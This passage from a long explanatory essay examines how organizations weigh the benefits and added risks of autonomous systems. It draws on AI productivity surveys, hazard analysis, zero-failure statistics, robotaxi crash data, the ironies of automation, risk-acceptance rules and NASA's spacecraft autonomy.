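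The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because the bot may have answered 2,000 a week while demand rose by more than that. In that case the bot was useful, but the bank still needed its staff. Even without any rise in demand, the bank's figure was weak support for its decision, because 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 workers is about nine per person per working day, a light load for most call centres.

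Job cuts are a poor measure of what AI saves. The bank announced about 120 further cuts in 2026 during a programme to adopt AI, including 43 at its subsidiary Bankwest. Automation directly affected only six of those 43 jobs, according to Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*.

A better estimate would include what happens after the conversation ends. If a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations for $1 each instead of $5, it saves $4,000. Suppose that an extra 150 customers then need a human agent, at $8 each, and that 10 customers worth $200 each leave. The saving falls to $800. The customer service department might still report $4,000, because the lost customers appear in another department's accounts.

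### Individual gains and company profits

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. About 80% of those who used AI in their jobs said it made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, a share that had hardly changed in a year even though more organizations were using AI widely. Both figures are opinions, and many respondents may not know how AI affected profit, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

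Bottlenecks may explain part of the gap. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea for a new feature and its release. An agent that doubles the speed of coding cuts the total time by only 15%, and even one that wrote the code instantly would cut it by only 30%. In general, if a step takes a share s of the total time, making it k times faster saves s × (1 − 1/k) of the total.

The rest of the process may also slow down. Suppose reviewing code takes another 20% of the original time, and reviewers need 50% longer because there is more code to read. That adds back 10% of the original total, so the overall saving shrinks from 15% to 5%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes some evidence of this in data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but review time,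 bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had grown several times faster than their output. Faros had no randomized control group, so other changes at these companies may be partly responsible. Still, the data are a good reason not to treat the number of code changes, which AI companies like to cite, as a measure of benefit.

About 6% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the idea that companies must remove bottlenecks before they see much benefit, but well-managed companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money.

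Google DeepMind faces the same problem when it estimates how much AI speeds up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the process end to end. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

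In November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If research would otherwise have slowed, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out, AI could be making a large contribution while progress stays on its old trend. Nobody can observe what the lab would have achieved without AI. The lab's incentives also differ between the two settings, since faster self-improvement counts as a risk in a safety report, where it may call for more safeguards, and as an achievement in an interview.

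### Optimism and the record of past projects

Organizations usually have to decide before they can measure the benefit, so they rely on forecasts. These can suffer from optimism bias, the tendency to expect better results than the evidence supports. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working with a team on a school textbook that they expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that roughly 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on, and the book took eight years to finish.

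Kahneman called the team's first estimate an inside view, because they based it on their own plan and their progress so far. An outside view starts with what happened to comparable projects. It accounts for delays from events that nobody could have listed in advance, such as illness or a change of government, because similar events delayed some of those projects.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. In 2005, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found that passenger numbers on 27 rail projects were on average about half of what planners had predicted. Forecasts for 183 road projects were also often wrong, but showed no strong tendency to be too high. A planner who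 put roads and railways in the same class would therefore correct road forecasts too much and rail forecasts too little.

McKinsey's surveys allow a rough forecast of this kind. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected a reduction in the following year. If the same proportion of expected reductions happens, about 17% will report one in 2027. However, one earlier forecast is a very small reference class, and AI is changing quickly. Old results can also make a forecast too pessimistic. METR's estimate for its original programmers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving within about a year.

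Flyvbjerg also argues that some forecasts are too high because the forecasters want a project approved. More careful thinking won't fix that. It may help to have someone who gains nothing from the approval make the estimate, and to compare the estimate with the results afterwards.

The forecast for a chosen project can be too high even when nobody is biased. If a company considers ten uses for an agent, each actually worth $100,000 a year, its estimates might be right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $30,000. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about $146,000 on average, because choosing the highest estimate also selects the largest upward error. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. The remedy is to shrink high estimates towards the average for similar projects, and by more when the evidence behind them is weak.

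### Benefits that measurement misses

Careful measurement can also make a benefit look too small. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a programmer has seven tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first seven, the trial shows a saving of 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces her time from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%.

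Early trials may also measure performance before people have learned to use a machine well. Redmond and colleagues found that robotic hip operations became significantly faster after the first 35 cases. An organization that judges a new system by its first month will count the time lost to learning but miss most of the benefit.

Profit is an incomplete measure too. If every bank cuts its costs with the same software, competition may force them all to lower their fees. Their profits would stay the same, and their customers would get the benefit.

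The people an organization harms by refusing autonomy are especially easy to overlook. Suppose that 50 patients a year at the clinic without an eye specialist have retinal disease. If the clinic refers everyone to a distant specialist, 30 of them make the journey and get a diagnosis, and the other 20 go undiagnosed. Software that examines everyone on the spot would miss 5 of the 50. It would therefore find 15 more cases a year, although the specialist would have diagnosed about 3 of the 5 patients it missed.

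Those five patients would have a wrong result in their medical records and perhaps grounds for a lawsuit. Most of the 20 who never travelled would not know that anyone could have helped them. A clinic that counts only the harm it can trace to its own decisions would reject the software and leave more people to go blind. The lives saved are sometimes easier to see, as when a fighter aircraft automatically pulls up before it hits the ground. But nobody can name the patients whom the sedation machine SEDASYS would have helped if more hospitals had bought it.

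Delay also harms patients, so requiring a long trial before any use of the software could do more harm than the findings would justify. If a health service has ten clinics that could use the software but only enough equipment for five this year, it can choose the five by lottery. The others then serve as a control group until their equipment arrives, and no patient waits longer than the shortage already required.

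## How the added risk is estimated and what makes it acceptable

An organization can often measure the time a machine saves within weeks, but the accidents that matter most may not happen during a trial. It therefore has to estimate the added risk by working out how the machine could cause harm and by drawing careful conclusions from a record with few or no accidents. It then needs a rule for deciding whether that risk is acceptable.

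### Looking for hazards before they cause harm

A hazard analysis usually starts with the harm an organization wants to prevent and works back to the conditions that could cause it. For an agent that deletes old databases to save storage, the harm might be the permanent loss of customer records, and the hazard is that the agent can delete a database someone still needs. Analysts list possible causes, such as a wrong label or a failed backup. Many organizations then rate each hazard by severity and probability, using a matrix like the one in the US military standard.

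A risk matrix helps engineers decide which hazards to deal with first, but it is too coarse for comparing a risk with a benefit. If one probability band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, hazards at the two ends get the same rating although one is ten times as likely as the other. Analysts can also lower a rating without making anything safer by splitting a hazard into narrower ones. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 500 a year belongs in a higher band, but if it is split into ten hazards of 1 in 5,000 each, all ten fall into the lower band. The organization should therefore add up the probabilities of all the hazards that lead to the same harm.

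Traditional methods concentrate on parts that break, but software can cause an accident even when every part works as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which also covers these accidents. According to Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs*, STPA treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures.

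STPA has four steps. First, the analysts define the losses and hazards. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the database example, managers set the agent's permissions, the agent sends commands to the databases, and the databases return a record of when someone last opened them. Third, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, and fourth, they look for scenarios that could lead to those actions.

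Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires. The agent never orders a backup.
- It gives an unsafe command. The agent deletes a database that the billing department uses.
- It gives a safe command too early or too late. The agent deletes a database before the backup has finished.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it for too long. The agent stops copying a database halfway through.

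Thomas adds that accidents often happen when the controller has an incorrect model of the process it controls. Suppose the agent treats a database as unused if nobody has opened it for 90 days, but the company's accountants need it once a year. The agent will delete it even if the disks, the network and the agent's own code all work correctly. An engineer who only looked for things that could break would miss this problem. Once analysts find it, the company can easily fix it by making the agent check the past 13 months of use.

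In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) says STPA can also help find human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and harmful interactions between systems. But STPA doesn't estimate how often an accident will happen, and analysts can still overlook scenarios. To estimate an accident rate, the organization needs a record of the system in use or under test.

### What a clean record proves

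Suppose the agent has the same small probability p of a destructive mistake in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

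Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is an upper bound on its true rate with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury in which a patient lost a limb or died, yet the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the report.

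If a company wants 95% confidence that its agent makes a destructive mistake less than once in 100,000 actions, it needs about 300,000 trials without one, or 60 days at 5,000 actions a day. If the agent makes one mistake, the company needs about 474,000 trials in total, because one mistake in n trials is consistent with rates up to about 4.7/n.

Good agents can fail this test. An agent that averages one destructive mistake per million actions makes them at a tenth of the rate the company allows, but it still has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300,000 trials.

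The number of trials needed becomes a much bigger obstacle when the harm is very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

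Even that record would support only a claim that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers. If their death rate were similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Less severe harms are easier to study because they are more common. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than the human one.

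Waymo, a robotaxi company, has almost reached the 275-million-mile figure. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general but not about deaths alone, which are a small part of the total. Waymo (2026) said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take 42 years.

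Waymo has an interest in these figures, but a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours its cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read Waymo's crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

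An upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate. After 300,000 clean trials, the true rate could be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that using upper bounds to be cautious can lead to worse decisions. It recommends using all the available information to assign a probability to each possible rate. For instance, a company could consider how often similar agents have made destructive mistakes.

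*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds makes them more pessimistic. Suppose an agent has completed a ten-step task 3,000 times without a mistake. The bound for each step is 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten bounds gives 1 in 100 for the task. But the bound calculated directly from the 3,000 clean tasks is only 1 in 1,000. A company that added the bounds might reject a useful agent because of a bound ten times higher than the evidence supports.

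### Changed conditions and identical copies

The rule of three assumes that future trials will be like past ones. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's observation that Kalra and Paddock's inference requires both the car and the way people use it to stay the same. Similarly, an agent's record of safely deleting 300,000 test databases is little evidence that it can safely delete databases in a format it has never seen.

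Waymo's experience on freeways is a recent example. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, partly because of a separate incident involving highway patrol cars, and called their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already suspended freeway rides once that year after similar incidents in May, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company made corrections and began restoring the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

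Waymo said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have raised its crash rate. But its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways from the human figures, and a low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will behave at a freeway construction site.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. If a company updates its agent every month and runs 150,000 trials between updates, no version will complete 300,000. The company can reuse some old evidence if an update is small, but how much is a matter of judgment. It should at least repeat the tests that earlier versions passed, since a correction in one place can cause a mistake in another.

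The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Three human drivers at that construction closure might have made three different decisions, but three cars running the same software will probably make the same one. Likewise, a company that tests an agent 1,000 times on each of 300 databases has 300,000 trials but only 300 different situations. If the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on its failure rate in a new situation is about 3/300, or 1%.

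Shared flaws can also turn many small accidents into one large one. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing its data. If the failures are independent, about one company will lose its data each year, and there will very rarely be more than five. If the failures all depend on the same hidden flaw, there will probably be no losses for years, and then all 1,000 companies may lose their data at once. The expected number of losses is one per year in both cases, but the shared flaw could bankrupt an insurer, and years without a loss would be little evidence that the flaw was absent.

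A company can limit this kind of loss by installing each update on a few machines first. It can also have a different program, or a simple fixed rule, control the most destructive actions.

### What happens to the human fallback

Organizations often rely on a person to take over when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation makes that person less able to do it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for years may have become a beginner again. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

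Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an automatic system fails suddenly, the operator has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Watching for rare failures is difficult too. According to research Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers may require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

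Human supervision has a deeper problem when an organization installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can't check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and may not be able to tell which are wrong. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer an impossible task. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her observations to office workers who supervise AI agents. For example, an employee who no longer manages databases may not recognize the name of the database the accountants need.

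These effects can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a plant's control system makes 10 dangerous errors a year, and an operator who regularly intervenes catches 8 of them. An upgrade reduces the errors to 5, but the operator gets less practice and catches only 2. Uncaught errors rise from 2 to 3 a year.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on simulators. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine should shut it down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response can be fast enough. She concluded that if engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

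The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. An organization's alternatives to autonomy are also likely to get worse over time. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. After ten years of autonomy, an organization that wants to return to human control may have no one left who can do the job.

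### Four rules for accepting a risk

Suppose a city is considering replacing its bus drivers with software. Each year, 200,000 people travel in the buses or in cars near them, and 20,000 people cycle on the same roads. The city expects the following numbers of serious injuries a year:

| | People in vehicles | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Software | 6 | 8 | 14 |
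| Software with two safeguards | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The safeguards are better sensors, which prevent three injuries to cyclists and cost $600,000 a year, and remote supervisors, who prevent two injuries to people in vehicles and cost $1 million a year.

British safety law generally requires organizations to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, a court ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The law sets no fixed multiple, so suppose the city values preventing a serious injury at $200,000 and considers a cost of more than three times that amount grossly disproportionate.

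The sensors cost $200,000 for each injury they prevent, so the city must buy them. At $500,000 per injury prevented, the supervisors would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the British rule still requires them. Running the buses at half speed might prevent two more injuries for $5 million, or $2.5 million each, so the city could refuse. This rule makes the city keep looking for improvements even when the software is already safer than human drivers, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the remaining nine injuries are too many.

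Germany's ethics commission on automated driving instead concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. The software meets this standard without any safeguards, because it would cause 14 serious injuries a year and human drivers would cause 20. By Kalra and Paddock's method, however, the city would need almost two and a half years of full driverless service, with about 34 serious injuries, to have an 80% chance of confirming that the software is safer.

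The result also depends on which human drivers the city compares the software with. Teoh and colleagues note that average crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing with the average is the right way to estimate how software changes the number of crashes on today's roads, but it doesn't show how well a careful person could drive. Bus drivers are probably more careful than average, so the city should use its own drivers' record. It should also consider improving the buses they drive. If automatic brakes would reduce injuries with human drivers from 20 to 13, the software without safeguards would no longer be the safer choice.

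A lower crash rate per mile may not reduce the total number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel out their safety benefit by adding traffic. With a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, robotaxis would cause more crashes overall if they drove more than about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

A fixed ceiling limits the risk to each person, whatever the total risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has suggested that an activity should impose at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year on a member of the public. Suppose the city sets its ceiling for serious injury at 1 in 3,000 a year. Human bus drivers injure 1 in 5,000 cyclists, which is within the ceiling. The software injures 1 in 2,500 and fails, although it easily passed the comparison with human drivers. With both safeguards, it injures 1 in 4,000 and passes.

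The ceiling protects cyclists from a danger that doesn't show up in the total, but any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. A ceiling can also do harm if it applies only to machines. If human drivers injured 1 in 2,000 cyclists, this ceiling would ban software that injured 1 in 2,500 but allow the human drivers to keep driving.

The fourth rule is to accept a residual risk if the benefits outweigh it, as the international standard for medical devices allows. If the software saves the city $10 million a year in wages, it passes, since it also reduces injuries. But software that injured 60 people a year would pass too, because 40 extra injuries at $200,000 each come to $8 million, which is less than the wage savings. The rule works better in medicine, where the patient who takes the risk usually also gets the benefit and can refuse treatment. The cyclists were not asked whether they accept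 the risk, and they receive little of the money saved on wages.

The city could combine the three rules. It could apply the ceiling to each group of people, add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and then compare the result with the best human-driven alternative. The software with both safeguards would pass all three tests. It passes the last because it causes 9 injuries a year, while human drivers with automatic brakes would cause 13.

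### Early deployment and new victims

Strict rules also cause deaths when they delay vehicles that would have prevented crashes. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated the number of these deaths across 500 possible futures, which varied in factors such as how fast driverless cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. Introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for them to improve further, in every future over the long term and in most futures over the short term.

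In one scenario in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), people can buy autonomous cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070.

The first self-driving cars would directly save relatively few lives. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would save about 370 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer did 80% of the driving, they would save over 26,000. The case for early deployment therefore depends mainly on whether it brings the second situation closer. Reaching it one year sooner would save as many lives as about 70 years of the first situation, and a one-year delay would lose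 as many.

Kalra and Groves expected early deployment to speed up improvement, because cars learn from the miles they drive and large improvements might be difficult to achieve before deployment. Waymo's record supports this only in part. After about 50 million driverless miles, its crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. Waymo did learn on public roads, but it improved that much without selling millions of barely better cars. A small service can apparently provide much of the learning while putting far fewer people at risk.

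Early accidents can also delay progress. Teoh and colleagues describe how a crash involving an Uber test car in 2018 and another involving a Cruise car reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes. Waymo continued, so neither crash stopped the whole industry. But Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could, and she thought the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the study.

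A more basic objection is that the people protected may not be the people harmed. The software without safeguards prevents ten injuries to people in vehicles and causes four more to cyclists. That is six fewer injuries in total, but a cyclist can object that the city has doubled her risk to make other people safer.

For a resident who both cycles and travels in vehicles, the software raises the annual risk from 2.8 in 10,000 with human drivers to 4.3 in 10,000, because the additional injuries fall on a much smaller group. This weakens an argument that defenders of early deployment might make, that everyone shares in the improvement because most people sometimes cycle and sometimes travel in vehicles. With both safeguards, the resident's risk is 2.7 in 10,000, slightly lower than with human drivers. Such a resident would have a reason to accept the safer version, but someone who only cycles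 would still be worse off than with human drivers.

The German commission accepted that programmers may aim to reduce the total number of people hurt, but it held that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Applied strictly, this rule could prohibit almost any new technology, since nearly all of them injure someone who would otherwise have been safe. A more workable version would require the city to reduce the cyclists' risk at least to its old level if it can do so at a reasonable cost, and to compensate those it still injures.

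To do this, the city must count injuries to each group separately, and the smallest groups provide the least evidence. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below to 269% above, so they couldn't tell whether cyclists were safer or in more danger. Waymo's later figures cover over five times as many miles and count only crashes with injuries. They include 9 crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. Cyclists who shared the road with the first cars had to take the risk before this evidence existed.

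## How space agencies decide to let spacecraft act alone

A probe millions of kilometres from Earth can seldom hurt anyone, so a space agency that gives it autonomy is mostly risking the mission. NASA first assigns the mission a risk class, which reflects how much chance of failure the agency will tolerate. Engineers then compare possible designs, and a named official accepts the risk that remains.

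### Four classes of mission

NASA (2024) divides robotic missions into classes A to D. It accepts the least risk in Class A missions, which are normally very complex and very important to the agency, with planned lifetimes of more than five years. Class D missions have lower priority and typically last less than a year. The head of the NASA division that sponsors the mission chooses its class early, after considering priority, complexity, cost and lifetime. A two-month mission could still be in Class A if its priority, complexity and cost justified it.

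A spacecraft's class determines how much protection against faults the engineers must build in. A Class A spacecraft has to tolerate faults in every critical item whose failure would prevent the mission from meeting its objectives. A Class D spacecraft needs this protection only where a failure could injure someone or cause collateral damage. A Class A project therefore tends to spend more or launch later rather than fly with a known weakness, while a Class D project has a tighter budget and accepts more technical risk.

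All four classes must follow the same rules on launch safety, nuclear materials, orbital debris and the contamination of other planets. Managers can accept more risk of losing a cheap spacecraft in a low class, but not more risk to other people's safety.

### Comparing designs at the same level of risk

The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) explains how to choose between designs. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) contains the current guidance. It was the first update of that handbook since 2011, according to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025).

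The process has six steps. The team states its objectives and how it will measure them, lists the alternatives, analyses the risk of each, writes up the analysis, and deliberates. The decision-maker then selects an alternative and accepts its risk, considering the analysis but not bound by it. The 2024 handbook also points out that minimizing risk is not a performance objective, since a spacecraft that never launched would meet it best.

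To compare alternatives fairly, the team works out what result it could promise with each at the same risk of falling short. Suppose a rover could either follow routes planned on Earth or choose its own. With routes planned on Earth, it would cover an average of 10 km a year, with a 90% chance of covering at least 9 km. Driving autonomously, it would average 14 km, but its distance would vary more, so the team could be 90% sure of only 7 km. If managers accept a 10% chance of missing their target, they can promise more by planning on Earth. If they accept a 30% chance, they might be able to promise 9.6 km with Earth-planned routes and 11 km with autonomy.

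A cautious mission team can therefore reject autonomy that would do better on average. That makes sense if the rover must reach a site 9 km away for the mission to succeed, but less sense if every extra kilometre is equally valuable.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The manager who accepts a risk needs the agreement of technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health. They must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager is entitled to make the decision, and that the risk is acceptable. If one of them disagrees, the decision goes to the next level of management. Even if they all agree, NASA requires the manager to report the decision one level up, so that someone can track the total risk from many separate decisions.

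When astronauts or pilots face the risk, their official spokesperson and their managers must consent on their behalf. NASA's Administrator does the same for the general public. This is a weak form of consent, because nobody asks the people at risk, but it makes someone responsible for considering them.

Under NASA's rules, a manager who cancels a promised test, relaxes a safety requirement or lets a project move on to its next phase may be accepting a risk, even without describing it that way, and must then justify it like any other accepted risk. The manager must also record the assumptions behind each acceptance and review them at set intervals. On Class D missions, managers may wait until major milestones and the final review before flight to formally accept risks, unless the safety of staff or the public is at stake.

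### When signal delay makes autonomy safer

Amini, Azari and colleagues argue in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) that when a spacecraft's situation can change faster than people on Earth can respond, relying on a preset plan adds risk and autonomy reduces it.

In 2005, NASA's Deep Impact mission had to hit a comet about 7 km across at a speed of 10 km per second. The comet was about 133 million km from Earth, so sending a picture to Earth and getting a reply would have taken about 15 minutes. The impactor covered about 9,000 km in that time. People on Earth couldn't determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit in advance, so the impactor had to steer itself.

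Spacecraft may also need to respond quickly to faults. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, reports that spacecraft built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used autonomy mainly to detect faults and put themselves in a safe state, since a fault can occur when nobody is in contact. But if this protection shuts down a probe's engine while the probe is trying to enter orbit, the probe may fly past the planet as it waits for instructions. Nesnas and colleagues report that operators often disable or restrict fault protection during critical events for this reason.

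Autonomy is usually optional in the quieter phases of a mission. Dawn, a NASA probe with an ion engine, once lost four days of thrust, which delayed its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days. Software that could restore normal operation might have avoided most of the delay, but the delay did not end the mission.

Optional autonomy can still be valuable. The Curiosity rover has software that picks rocks for its laser to analyse. With this software, 93% of the laser's targets were the type of rock scientists preferred, compared with 24% when the rover aimed blindly. Amini and colleagues calculate that NASA could have saved $480 million over ten years if it had operated its science missions 20% more efficiently, but the 20% is an assumption rather than a measured effect of autonomy.

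### Remote Agent and the fault that testing missed

Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in 1998 to test new technologies, carried a program called Remote Agent. Operators gave the program goals instead of detailed commands. It planned how to meet them, carried out the plan and diagnosed faults.

NASA intended Remote Agent to run the spacecraft throughout the mission. When its development fell behind schedule, managers switched to more conventional software based on Mars Pathfinder's and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment lasting a few days. The change also limited what NASA could lose, because the conventional software could take back control and operators could end the experiment by command.

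Remote Agent took control on May 17, 1999. The next day, the team noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a fault known as a deadlock. The deadlock required such unlikely timing that it had never appeared in ground tests.

The team stopped the Remote Agent experiment and found the cause of the fault within hours. They decided not to correct it in flight because new code would have needed thorough testing and the fault was unlikely to recur in the short time left. They designed a six-hour run for May 21 that covered the remaining objectives, and Remote Agent completed it. The decision was sensible for such a short run, but over a mission of several years, the same small probability per hour would have been a good reason to correct the program.

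NASA might have caught the fault by using model checking on more of the program. This method searches a model of a program for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. Before the flight, NASA researchers had used it on one part of Remote Agent and found five timing errors. The deadlock in flight came from a very similar error in a part they had not checked.

Cancro reports that people testing the autonomy software of the STEREO spacecraft needed about 14 staff hours per requirement, while model checking handled up to one requirement per second. But model checking can't find errors that the model leaves out, and it becomes impractical for very large models. Cancro doesn't consider it a substitute for tests on real hardware.

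### Layers of protection on Earth Observing-1

In 2003 and 2004, NASA tested the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment software on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that had already completed its main mission. The software examined images in orbit, looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and planned further observations without waiting for people to request them. It could also discard images that showed mostly cloud.

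Autonomy made better use of the satellite and made it cheaper to operate. Signal delay was not the reason for it, because the satellite was close to Earth. The project's team reported that the software saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs, and NASA kept using it long after the experiment ended.

The team tested the functions in orbit step by step before letting the software plan and carry out observations itself. It also gave the satellite several layers of protection. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so operators checked that every command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off. The planning program scheduled the two commands together, and a separate program monitored how long the instrument had been on. If all of this failed, the satellite's original fault protection would switch the instrument off.

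The layers were not fully independent, since a wrong figure for how long the instrument could safely stay on might have affected all of them. But they protected the satellite against many mistakes in the new software, and NASA had less to lose from a mistake than it did at the start of the mission.

### Perseverance's landing and driving

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars on February 18, 2021. Its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and a radio signal needed about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so controllers on Earth could not have intervened. NASA had chosen Jezero Crater, a scientifically attractive site that also had cliffs, boulders and sand dunes. The spacecraft used terrain-relative navigation, which finds a spacecraft's position by comparing camera images with a stored map, then steers it towards safe ground.

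NASA's engineers estimated that the chance of a safe landing at Jezero was 80% to 85% without this system and 99% with it. The mission cost about $2.7 billion, so the system reduced the expected loss from at least $400 million to about $27 million.

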